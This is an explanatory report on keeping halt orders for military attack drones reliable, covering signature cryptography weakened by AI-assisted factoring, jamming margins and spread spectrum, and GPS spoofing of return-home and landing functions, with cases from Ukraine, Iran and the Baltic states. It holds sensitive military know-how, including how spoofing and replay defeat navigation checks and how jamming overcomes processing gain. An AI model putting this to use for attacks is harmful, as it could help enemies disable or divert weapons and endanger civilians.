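A weapon may stay in service for thirty years, and in 2026 AI systems weakened some of the mathematics that such weapons use. Someone who records an encrypted message today can still benefit from reading it in ten years, but a halt order forged ten years late is worthless. Years of work can still help a forger if a weapon keeps the same public key for life, because an enemy can take the key from a captured example and work out the private one. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* cites fixed public keys as an example of a signature use that needs urgent replacement before quantum computers arrive.

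The security of RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into the two primes that produced it. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit RSA number, the second record in 16 days. The same month, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described a practical way to forge signatures for 1,024-bit keys without factoring them.

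Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that in November two of Google DeepMind's AI agents repeated the September forgery experiment with 391 core-years of computing instead of 1,380. A core-year is one processor core running for a year. The calculation took 3.2 days, against five months for the original. But the attacker must first get the signing device to process about four billion inputs of the attacker's choice, which would take 127 years at a command post that signed one order every second. The method also fails if the device hashes each message itself, as a device that signs halt orders should.

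DeepMind's second result could matter more to armed forces. Factoring one 1,024-bit key directly would take 500,000 to a million core-years. DeepMind proposed sharing the preparatory work between keys. The preparation would take about as much computation as breaking one key, and each further key would then take about a thirtieth of that. An enemy with 300,000 cores, the most that DeepMind used in its forgery experiment, would need 20 to 40 months to factor a single key directly, so a force that replaced its key every month would be safe. After the preparation, each new key would take 20 to 40 days, and monthly replacement would no longer be enough. Nobody has yet implemented the method, and the saving is an estimate from a mathematical model.

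These results are a good reason to remove 1,024-bit keys from any weapon that still has them. The American standards agency NIST has long disallowed them for new signatures but still permits their use for checking old ones, and old weapons contain equipment that only checks signatures. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against the DeepMind methods.

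In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so better programming cannot remove them. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods. They also brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

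The statement does not name the affected algorithms, but Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, said, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him alongside a National Security Agency (NSA) notice telling operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. Under American law, those systems include equipment that is part of a weapon. Quantum computers may make this move more urgent, since Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that they could threaten both RSA and elliptic curves sooner than many scientists predicted.

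If Prince is right, the signature that takes 3.2 seconds to send is the one in doubt. The NSA's approved list specifies ML-DSA-87, a larger version of ML-DSA-44, as a replacement. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes and would take 231 seconds to send at 160 bits per second.

The prospects for a shorter post-quantum signature also worsened in 2026. HAWK, a candidate in NIST's competition for additional signatures, would have taken about 28 seconds to send. In July a researcher at Anthropic, working with the model Mythos Preview, found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. HAWK has since left the competition, according to Keyfactor, a company that sells cryptographic products. SQIsign, whose signatures of about 150 bytes would take 7.5 seconds to send, is still a candidate, but a faster algorithm for the mathematical problem behind it, also from July, may force its designers to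 change its parameters.

The hash methods held up best over the year. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, relies on hash functions alone, so a serious break in the common hash functions would have damaged it. Quantum computers threaten hashes much less than they threaten RSA, and a cautious designer can double the secret to 256 bits, which takes 1.6 seconds to send. A hash secret with its check value loaded by cable is therefore the best choice for a simple halt order over a slow link, as long as the drone keeps its own time.

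Even that choice may not last thirty years. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA also wants systems in which operators can swap one algorithm for another. A weapon built this way needs a receiver whose checking software can be changed, and an enemy who could change it would no longer need to forge anything. New algorithms should therefore reach the drone only by cable, with a hash-based signature that it checks before installing them. This can be done in a hangar, where a two-minute signature is acceptable.

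## Getting a genuine halt order through jamming

Signatures and secret codes stop a drone from accepting an enemy's orders, but they don't help a genuine order get through jamming. *EP for Communications*, a U.S. Air Force Academy lesson on protecting radio links, explains that encryption hides a message's contents but a jammer can drown out an encrypted signal as easily as an unencrypted one. Whether a jammed drone receives a halt order depends on how much power reaches its antenna from the jammer and from the order's transmitter, and on how the order's signal uses its power.

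### The contest of received power

Radio waves spread out as they travel, so in free space the power that a receiver picks up falls with the square of the distance. The order and the jamming each make a one-way trip to the drone, and U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* compares them by dividing one received power by the other. If both transmitters have equal antennas, the ratio is:

J/S = (P_j / P_s) × (d_s / d_j)²

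J and S are the received powers of the jamming and the order, P_j and P_s are the powers that the jammer and the command post transmit, and d_j and d_s are their distances from the drone.

As an illustration, suppose the command post transmits 10 watts from 50 km away and the jammer transmits 100 watts from 5 km away:

J/S = (100 / 10) × (50 / 5)² = 10 × 100 = 1,000

The jammer is ten times as powerful and ten times as close, and its closeness strengthens its signal at the receiver much more than its extra power does. Engineers write such ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-ten logarithm of the ratio, so 1,000 becomes 30 dB. Multiplying a power by ten adds 10 dB, and doubling it adds about 3 dB.

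The jammer's advantage grows during an attack, because the drone flies away from its own transmitter and towards the enemy's. Suppose the jammer is beside the target, 55 km from the command post, and the drone can read an ordinary signal only if it arrives ten times as strong as the jamming. The drone would lose the command post's signal 5 km after take-off.

### Spreading the signal

An ordinary signal concentrates its energy in a narrow slice of the radio spectrum, and the jammer can aim all its power at the same slice. Spread spectrum sends the signal across a much wider band, using a code that the transmitter and receiver share. In its direct-sequence form it works like this:

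1. The transmitter multiplies each bit by a fast, random-looking sequence of +1s and −1s, called chips.
2. The drone multiplies everything it receives by the same sequence, which turns the order's chips back into the original bit.
3. The jamming doesn't match the sequence, so the same multiplication flips its sign at random from one chip to the next.
4. The receiver adds up the chips. Those of the order reinforce each other, while the jamming mostly cancels out.

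With *N* chips per bit, the order adds up to *N* times its original strength, while the jamming adds up to only about √*N* times its own. Power is proportional to the square of strength, so the order's power grows by a factor of *N*² and the jamming's by about *N*, which improves the ratio of order to jamming by a factor of about *N*. This factor, called the processing gain, equals the spread bandwidth divided by the data bandwidth, or roughly the width of the band in hertz divided by the number of bits per second.

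A short, slow message therefore gains far more than a fast one. A halt order sent at 160 bits per second and spread over 10 MHz gains a factor of 62,500 (10,000,000 ÷ 160), or 48 dB. The table compares three kinds of traffic under the same 30 dB of jamming, using illustrative data rates and a receiver that needs the signal to end up 10 dB stronger than the jamming.

| Traffic | Bits per second | Processing gain | Lead over the jamming | Margin after the 10 dB needed |
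|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt order | 160 | 48 dB | 18 dB | 8 dB to spare |
| Steering commands | 10,000 | 30 dB | 0 dB | 10 dB short |
| Video | 4,000,000 | 4 dB | −26 dB | 36 dB short |

The video row slightly overstates the effect of jamming, because video travels from the drone to the pilot, who is further from the jammer. If the pilot sits at the command post and the drone transmits 10 watts, the jamming is only about 9 dB stronger than the video at the pilot's receiver. The feed is still 15 dB short of what it needs.

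So a commander can still stop a drone after jamming has blocked its steering commands. In the same example, steering commands fail 13 km from the jammer, while the halt order works until the drone is 2 km away. At 50 metres per second, the drone takes nearly four minutes to fly between those points, and a 128-bit halt order takes 0.8 seconds to send. During the last 2 km, which take about 42 seconds, no radio order from the command post will reach the drone.

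Real equipment does somewhat worse because of system losses. The textbook *EW 102* calculates the jamming margin by subtracting both these losses and the lead that the receiver needs from the processing gain. Losses of 3 dB would cut the spare 8 dB to 5, and the enemy could remove the rest by raising the jammer's power from 100 watts to a little over 300.

Frequency hopping also spreads the signal, by changing channel on a schedule known to the sender and receiver. The American SINCGARS radio hops 111 times a second between 30 and 88 MHz. A jammer must divide its power among all the channels or block only some of them. At about 14,000 bits per second, a 128-bit order fits into one nine-millisecond hop. If the enemy blocks a third of the channels, six copies of the order sent on randomly chosen channels would all be blocked only once in 729 attempts. But nine milliseconds may be long enough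 for a modern jammer to find each new channel and follow the signal.

With the hash method alone, a captured drone holds no secret worth stealing, but both of these methods require the drone to store a spreading code or hopping schedule to receive anything. An enemy who extracts it from a wreck can transmit jamming that matches it, which removes the processing gain. The enemy could then block a genuine halt order but still couldn't forge one. To limit the damage, crews can load a new code before each flight, and headquarters can give each group of ten drones its own code. Headquarters would then have to send the order 25 times to reach 250 drones, which takes 20 seconds.

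### Other ways to strengthen the link

Designers can add several other measures to the 8 dB of spare margin. The gains below are illustrative and apply to the same example.

| Measure | Gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna at the command post that concentrates power tenfold | 10 dB | Covers only part of the sky at a time |
| Antenna on the drone that weakens the jamming a hundredfold | 20 dB | Price, weight and computing; several jammers can defeat it |
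| Sending the order ten times as slowly | 10 dB | 8 seconds instead of 0.8 |
| A 1-watt relay 5 km from the drone | 10 dB | Another aircraft to keep alive near the enemy |
| A second frequency band | 3 dB if the jammer splits its power | A second receiver; no gain if each band has its own jammer |

Better antennas often help more than bigger transmitters. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022), an article in the electronic-warfare journal JED, attributes most improvement in both communications and jamming to antennas, since a directional antenna strengthens a signal when sending and when receiving. The attacker's drone also benefits from its position, usually with the jammer ahead of it and its own command post behind.

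Repeating the order helps when interference comes and goes. Under steady jamming, it helps only if the receiver adds the copies together, which is equivalent to sending the order more slowly. If headquarters stretched the 128 bits over the commander's whole two minutes, the processing gain would rise to about 70 dB, and the jammer would need nearly 100 kilowatts to block the order. But the receiver would have to keep its chips aligned with the transmitter's the whole time. A drone flying at 50 metres per second moves 6 km in two minutes, which shifts the alignment by about 200 chips. The drone may also reach its target before the order is complete.

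Relays shorten the link, and according to JED the link's length matters as much as the jammer's strength. They also get the signal round the curve of the Earth. With a 10-metre mast at the command post, a drone 50 km away has to fly at about 80 metres or higher to have a line of sight, and processing gain can't help it below that height. A relay can pass on a signed order without the secret key used to sign it, so each drone that receives the order could repeat it to its neighbours, though doing so would reveal its position. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes the rise of unmanned motherships that carry small attack drones towards the front, and these would be natural places for a relay.

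A satellite link also gets around hills and the horizon, and a drone can receive it through an antenna on its back while its body blocks some of the jamming from the ground. But a satellite 550 km up is 11 times as far away as the command post, which weakens the signal by 21 dB that other parts of the link must make up. Satellite service can also be interrupted. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that Starlink interruptions threatened Ukraine's progress against Russian drones.

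All these measures depend on a receiver that stays switched on. This uses little energy in flight. But on a weapon that waits on the ground, a 1-watt receiver uses 168 watt-hours in a week, which could be a small drone's whole battery. If the receiver switches on for only one second in every minute, it needs less than 3 watt-hours a week, but headquarters must then keep sending the order for at least a minute.

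When a ceasefire begins, the side jamming the drones may also want the halt order to reach them, since they are flying at its own troops. It could agree to switch off its jammers for a few seconds at set times. Sending a halt order takes less than a second, and pilots could do little in a gap of a few seconds. This works only if everyone with a jammer takes part, including any faction that wants the ceasefire to fail.

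### Jamming in Ukraine, 2025–2026

The war in Ukraine gives some support to the calculation. *Ukraine's DIY drones defy Russian jamming* describes Schwennesen's visit in January 2026 to a workshop where a Ukrainian strike unit assembles its drones. The control links, which developers had adapted from hobby equipment, had proved remarkably resistant to Russian jamming. They hop between frequencies, switch channels automatically and can use several receivers. Video was the persistent weakness. Analogue video signals are wide and powerful, so Russian jammers can easily find and overpower them. One engineer explained that the Russians were trying to blind the pilot rather than take control of the drone.

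Processing gain predicts this pattern, although Schwennesen relied on what engineers told him and gave no loss rates. The hopping schedule in the engineers' system is also predictable by design, so an enemy could in theory imitate the signal. The Russians had not exploited this weakness much, and their units were much better at broad noise than at systematic deception.

Ukrainian jammers have had more success against some Russian control links. For *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interviewed an officer of the 112th Territorial Defence Brigade, call sign Secret, whose unit helps protect Kyiv. He said that some jammed drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. By switching the jammer on and off, the unit can keep a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. For a time, the unit also sent Russian drones a false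 command to reconnect to their operator. The drones dropped the original link, failed to find another and fell to the ground.

Secret's unit caused false halts through both jamming and forgery. The circling is an example of what Scharre calls behavioral hacking. Authentication would have defeated the false command but not prevented the circling. Secret also showed the reporters maps on which Russian drones began to avoid his position after the jammer arrived, so a jammer can protect an area without bringing down any drones.

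Estimates of total losses are less reliable. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, an undated article apparently from late 2024, relayed a figure for Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. "Lost" may include drones that crashed, turned back or flew off course, and the figure is probably too old to use for a weapon designed now. Russian equipment has since improved in at least one respect. Researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) credit the bombs' better accuracy this year to modernised satellite-navigation equipment. Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary". A designer should expect the 8 dB in the example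 to be temporary too, and leave room to increase it.

### Drones that need no radio

Armies on both sides have also responded to jamming by doing without radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video. There is no radio signal to jam, but the spool the drone carries limits its range and payload, as Dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026) explains.

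These drones have spread quickly. They now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (2026). The share across all forces is probably lower. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) put it in April at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, without giving a source. In August Ukraine's procurement agency opened its first tender for fibre-optic attack drones built to defence ministry specifications, LB.ua's *Військовим вперше закуплять FPV-дрони на оптоволокні за характеристиками Міноборони* (2026) reported. Russia is also increasingly using a cable-controlled version of the Molniya attack drone in several parts of the front, according to the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov in NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya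 drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*.

Other drones keep the radio link for most of the flight and steer themselves at the end, where jamming is strongest. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that pilots still flew the drones by hand, and that neural networks recognised objects and guided the final approach. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* likewise concluded in September that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

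A Russian Molniya drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July had chosen its target itself, according to an analysis of the wreckage reported in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses the Bumblebee, a drone that can lock on to a target and hit it with or without a pilot, even under jamming, according to the same article. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelensky's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

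### When the owner cannot reach the weapon either

The owner of a weapon that needs no link, such as the V2U, may have no way to call it back. How serious this is depends on what replaced the radio.

A fibre-optic drone is the easiest to halt while its cable is intact, because the enemy cannot jam an order sent through the cable or easily insert a forged one. If the cable breaks, a drone without a radio cannot receive the order. Headquarters must also first get the order to the pilots, which means contacting 250 separate crews over networks that the enemy may also be jamming, and each crew has to believe the order.

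The risk from a self-guided drone begins when it locks on to its target. If that happens only in the last kilometre, the commander loses little control, because in the worked example a halt order from the command post would fail 2 km from the jammer anyway. If the drone selects a target by itself 20 km out, the commander loses about six minutes in which a halt order could have reached it.

This loss is mostly avoidable. Designers remove the pilot's link because video and steering commands fail under jamming, but a halt order can still get through. They could therefore leave out the video link and keep a small receiver that accepts only halt orders. The receiver transmits nothing that would reveal the drone. Jamming it cannot cause a false halt as long as the drone doesn't treat silence as an order to stop, and an enemy would have to guess a 128-bit secret to forge an order.

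Armies still have reasons to leave the receiver out. If a receiver cost $20, it would add $20 million to the cost of a million drones, and Schwennesen found that Ukrainian engineers weigh every such expense against the mission. A flaw in the receiver's software could also let an enemy break into the drone, a risk that a drone without any radio doesn't have. The case for leaving the receiver out is strongest for a cheap drone with a ten-minute flight, because the receiver has little time to be useful. It is much weaker for a drone that flies for hours or picks its own targets.

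### Stopping a force without reaching it

Some officers will answer that a jammed force can be stopped without a signal. Its drones run out of fuel or battery, software can end an attack after a set time or at a set boundary, and commanders can stop launching more drones. An enemy cannot defeat these limits by jamming because they don't depend on a link. They are also simple to test before take-off.

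Stopping further launches is the best of these methods, and for short-range drones it may be enough. If each flight lasts 20 minutes, the attack ends within 20 minutes of the last launch. But a long-range drone flying at 50 metres per second needs five and a half hours to cover 1,000 km, so drones launched just before a ceasefire could keep striking for hours after it begins.

Time limits work well against strays, such as a drone that has missed its target and is searching for another. They do much less against an attack that is going to plan, because the limit has to be long enough for the drone to reach its target. Suppose the 250 drones in the opening case reach their targets at an even rate between 6.40 and 7.00, and each has a 30-minute limit from 6.40. All 250 will strike before the limit ends. At 6.42, 225 are still in flight, and a radio order that reaches 80% of them then will stop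 180.

Boundaries have a similar weakness. Planners draw them around the area they intend to attack, so a boundary keeps a drone out of the next town but does not protect a hospital that headquarters discovers inside the area at 6.40. A drone also has to determine its position to stay within a boundary, and an enemy can interfere with that too.

Fuel is the least dependable limit on how long a waiting weapon stays dangerous. Ukrainian forces increasingly use fibre-optic drones for ambushes, according to 24 Канал's *Украина нашла новое применение для дронов на оптоволокне*. A drone that sits beside a road with its motors off uses very little energy, so it could remain dangerous for days after a ceasefire if its cable had broken or its crew had left. A timer that disarms the warhead after two days would remove most of that danger, but the owner would still need a working receiver to make the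 drone safe before then.

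## Protecting return-home and landing functions from false navigation signals

A drone can stay within a boundary or return home only if it knows where it is. Most drones get their position from navigation satellites, so an enemy who imitates the satellites' signals can make a drone's own safety functions end its attack. The codes that protect halt orders don't prevent this, because the enemy doesn't need to forge an order.

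### How a false position halts a drone

The attack has four steps, and only the first involves the enemy.

1. The enemy transmits signals that look like the satellites' and arrive slightly stronger.
2. The drone's receiver computes a false position from them.
3. The flight software compares that position with its home point, its boundary or its planned path.
4. The drone correctly carries out the response that its designers chose for that position.

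Suppose that a drone has lost its link and is flying home, and that false signals place it 30 km west of where it really is. It flies until its computed position matches its base, and lands 30 km east of the base. Other safety functions fail in similar ways:

| Safety function | What a false position can make the drone do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return home when the link fails | Land in the wrong place, perhaps on enemy ground | False halt |
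| Stay out of forbidden zones | Land or turn back because it computes that it is inside one | False halt |
| Break off outside the mission area | Give up before reaching the target | False halt |
| Hold height and position | Sink or drift until it crashes | False halt |
| Return after a genuine halt order | Fly somewhere else with its warhead | Missed halt, if the warhead is still armed |

An enemy forging navigation signals, like a jammer, benefits from being much closer to the drone than the satellites are. Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so with equal antennas, a transmitter 1 km from the drone can match the strength of a satellite's signal with one 400-millionth of the satellite's power. Civil signals also have a published format, which makes them easier to forge. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told a 2012 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives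 that the civil signals of GPS, the American system, are "like Monopoly money", detailed but with no built-in protection against forgery.

### The Texas experiments

Humphreys's group had tested the attack that June at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long, of a kind that police forces use. It carried an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation so that a drone can track its movement without outside signals.

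The drone hovered at about 60 feet while the team transmitted false signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The drone's receiver accepted them immediately. When the signals indicated that the drone was rising, the autopilot flew it downwards to compensate. A safety pilot took over when the drone was about 10 feet above the ground.

The Hornet Mini took its height directly from the altimeter and ignored the GPS height, but it still dived because its software used the false vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. Designers therefore can't rely on the presence of other sensors and have to trace every use of satellite data through the software.

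The receiver also had a standard integrity check, which discards any satellite signal that is inconsistent with the rest. Humphreys explained to the U.S. House of Representatives that the check failed because the false signals were all consistent with one another. This was a common-mode failure, since one transmitter was imitating all the satellites that the receiver treated as independent.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who owned the drone and knew where it was hovering. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the target as "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". Shepard and colleagues achieved only short-term control, and they stressed that precise steering is difficult. The attacker has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will react. Making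 the drone crash is much easier, and that is bad enough for a halt mechanism because a crash ends the mission just as a landing does.

*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) extended the analysis to moving drones, using a simplified model of how a drone flies, and distinguished overt attacks from covert ones. According to *Drones in Distress* (2019), a covert attacker tries to avoid setting off alarms in the receiver, such as one that reacts to a rise in radio noise. An overt attacker accepts the alarms, which may by themselves cause a false halt. If the drone lands whenever it detects false signals, an attacker who wants it to land has no reason to avoid the alarms.

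### The American drone that Iran captured

In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American surveillance drone, with little visible damage. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* gives the fullest version of Iran's account, from an unnamed engineer who was working on the captured aircraft. He said Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communication links, which forced it into autopilot, and then sent false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system indicated its base in Afghanistan. He said the landing damaged the underside because the two sites differed in height by a few metres.

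If he was right, Iran used two of the drone's safety responses in succession, without having to break the codes on the control link. Iran first triggered the return home and then determined where the drone would return to.

There are good reasons to doubt Iran's claims. American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". An expert quoted in the Iran Times doubted that Iranian air defences could even detect such an aircraft. The drone should also have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which Shepard and colleagues considered incredibly difficult to imitate. They called Iran's claims "highly questionable", but noted a conjecture that Iran could have jammed the military signals and imitated the civil ones, if the drone was programmed to switch to civil signals when it lost the military ones.

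The drone's condition is the best evidence for Iran's story, since American officials could not explain how Iran had obtained it intact. But a malfunctioning drone might also come down gently, so the incident doesn't establish that anyone has captured a military drone with false navigation signals. Designers should still check whether a drone can fall back on civil signals, because the Texas tests showed that false signals can mislead a drone that relies on them.

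### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

Both sides in the war in Ukraine send false navigation signals over wide areas. Ukraine's Pokrova system uses them against Russia's Shahed-type drones, some of which have strayed into Belarus. Russia uses them against the long-range drones that Ukraine sends to attack its ports and refineries, and in 2026 a small share of those strayed into countries not at war.

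In late March one Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania, another in Latvia, and a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia, according to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026) by OSW, a Polish research institute. OSW thought Russian electronic warfare had probably pushed them off course during attacks on the ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga. On 7 May a drone exploded at an oil depot in Latvia, 40 km from the Russian border, and damaged some empty tanks. Latvia's defence minister and then its prime minister resigned. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down another drone over Estonia. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones entered Baltic airspace in one night in November.

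Lithuania says that Russia is steering Ukrainian drones by using transmitters in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave on the Baltic coast, to take over their navigation and feed them false coordinates (Livingstone, 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*). Darius Kuliesius, a Lithuanian regulator, said there were 36 antennas there, up from three in early 2025, with a range of 450 km. He did not explain how the range was measured, and Moscow has frequently denied such accusations (Reuters, 2026, *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says*).

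A range of 450 km is plausible for airliners but not for low-flying drones. If the transmitter is on a 10-metre mast, as in the earlier radio example, a receiver 450 km away would have to be about 11 km up to be in its line of sight. A drone flying at 300 metres would be below the horizon beyond about 85 km. The Auvere chimney is more than 600 km from Kaliningrad, so if false signals sent that drone astray, they probably came from transmitters nearer the Gulf of Finland.

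Finnish investigators reached a compatible conclusion about four Ukrainian drones that came down in Finland in March and April. According to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), they found that nobody had aimed the drones at Finland and that strong interference with satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf, together with the weather, had sent them off course. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that Estonian prosecutors found no sign of a deliberate attack on Estonia, but closed the Auvere case in October because too little of the drone survived to show its origin.

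Officials disagree about whether Russia chose where the drones went. Ukraine's foreign minister said investigations had proved the diversion was deliberate in the Latvian case. Lithuania's foreign minister also called the diversions deliberate, but a presidential adviser told Reuters only that this was possible (*Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank*, 2026). *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, calls claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated". It points out that Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones towards north-western Russia and few have strayed.

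The Texas results favour the foundation's view. To steer drones precisely, an attacker must keep track of each one's true position, but a wide-area transmitter sends the same false signals to every drone in range. Russia can still foresee that some drones will cross the border. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States* argues that Russia therefore violated those countries' sovereignty, whatever it intended.

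In each of these cases the drone missed its target, which was probably all that Russia's air defenders needed. But a diverted drone still has fuel and explosives, and it may still be searching for a target. Just Security considers it conceivable that Russian jamming forced the drone over Latvia to rely on onboard AI, which mistook the Latvian oil depot for a Russian one. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports that Latvian military experts also suggested AI might explain why two drones came down near the same depot. If so, a false position is more dangerous when a drone recognises targets by their appearance, because it can complete the attack in the wrong country.

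An owner should therefore count diversion as a separate kind of failure from a false halt. The owner loses the drone if it lands in a field, but may also lose an ally's support if it hits that ally's oil depot.

### Signals that an enemy cannot easily imitate

Encrypted military signals are the oldest defence. An enemy without the key cannot generate them but can still jam them. If the signals are jammed, the drone should fall back on its own sensors and must not switch to civil signals.

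An enemy can also replay encrypted signals by receiving and retransmitting them a moment later, without decrypting them. A delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to a satellite's apparent distance. The quartz clock that was accurate enough to check a halt order's expiry time can drift by a microsecond in a twentieth of a second, so it would not reveal the delay.

Europe's Galileo satellites have offered authentication on a civil signal since July 2025. The service uses TESLA, the delayed-key method that also suits halt orders. Each satellite sends short tags with its navigation data and releases the key about 30 seconds later. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 1.5 km before it can check what it received. It also needs a roughly correct clock to reject tags made after the key's release.

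Galileo's larger weakness is that it authenticates the data in the signal, such as the satellite's orbit, but not the signal's arrival time, from which a receiver computes its position. An enemy can therefore delay genuine data, which will pass the check and still produce a false position. Shepard and colleagues described a stronger method, which puts unpredictable marks in the signal's spreading code. This prevents an enemy from preparing a false signal in advance, but the enemy could still retransmit a genuine one.

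### Checking the position against other evidence

An array of several antennas can detect false signals by their direction. Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while those from a single transmitter all arrive from one point, usually near the horizon. The array can also reduce its sensitivity in that direction. Weakening the false signal a hundredfold cuts the transmitter's reach to a tenth, unless the horizon already limits it. But an array of eight elements can suppress at most seven directions, and an enemy with 36 transmitting antennas could spread them out to send false signals from more directions than that.

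Inertial sensors need no external signal, so an enemy cannot deceive them by radio, but their position estimates drift over time. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, Humphreys estimated that false signals could simulate an acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s² in a small drone before a comparison with its inertial sensors revealed them. For a larger aircraft with better sensors, the limit might be 0.1 m/s².

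The better sensors help less than one would expect from these figures. An attacker can build up a false speed of 5 metres per second in 10 seconds at the higher limit and in 50 seconds at the lower one. The attacker can then hold the false speed constant, so a check on acceleration detects nothing, and the drone is 3 km off course ten minutes later. The software should therefore also compare positions over a longer period. But if a sensor has a constant error of 0.01 m/s², the position calculated from its readings is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten.

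Cameras can correct this drift by matching the ground below with a stored map. The trade magazine Inside GNSS describes two one-hour flights by a small drone that navigated without satellites, using inertial sensors, an infrared camera, a barometer and radios that measured distance. The radios relied on outside signals, which an enemy might jam. Cameras also do poorly over cloud, fresh snow and open water, and drones attacking Baltic ports may meet all three.

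Machine-learning detectors look for false signals in the receiver's data. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) calls them promising, but says that developers lack representative training data and have difficulty validating the detectors in real flight. A high accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose, as an illustration, that a detector makes one check per second and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of them. In an hour's flight with no enemy present, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

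1 − 0.999³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

If every alarm made a drone land, false alarms alone would halt nearly the whole force. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, but a single cause, such as a signal reflecting off a building, can trigger all of them.

### What a drone should do when it doubts its position

The most useful protection is a rule that satellite navigation data alone never makes a drone land, turn back or abandon its mission. An alarm for false signals should only make the drone stop using satellite navigation. It can then continue on its other sensors, and land only if independent evidence, such as camera images that match the expected location, confirms where it is. Crews should also remove civilian no-fly zones from the software before take-off, since an enemy could halt the drone by sending signals that falsely place it at a listed airport.

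When the satellite position is right and the other sensors are wrong, the rule lets a drone that has crossed its boundary fly on. A strike drone therefore needs a limit on how long it may fly armed without a trustworthy position.

*A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (Wan, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a drone that switches to an emergency mode when its detector finds false navigation signals. The drone then calculates its "escape time", the period for which its position error will stay tolerable, and uses that time to fly out of the transmitter's range.

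For a strike drone near a neutral country, the tolerable error is the distance to the border. If the border is 5 km away and the sensor error is again 0.01 m/s², the drone's position error reaches that limit after about 17 minutes (in a simplified calculation that ignores errors in measuring rotation). At 50 metres per second, the drone covers about 50 km in that time, which is more than enough to escape a transmitter like the one at White Sands but may not be enough to escape one with a horizon of 85 km. Each camera match restarts the time limit. If the drone still has no trustworthy position when the time runs out, it should disarm its warhead.

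An enemy could exploit this rule too, but would have to keep up the false signals for 17 minutes and defeat the camera. Far from any neutral territory, the owner can set a longer limit or none. Over the Gulf of Finland a short limit is sensible, even if some attacks fail as a result. Disarming removes most of the danger, though a falling drone can still injure people. All four drones that fell in Finland carried explosives, and only one exploded on impact.

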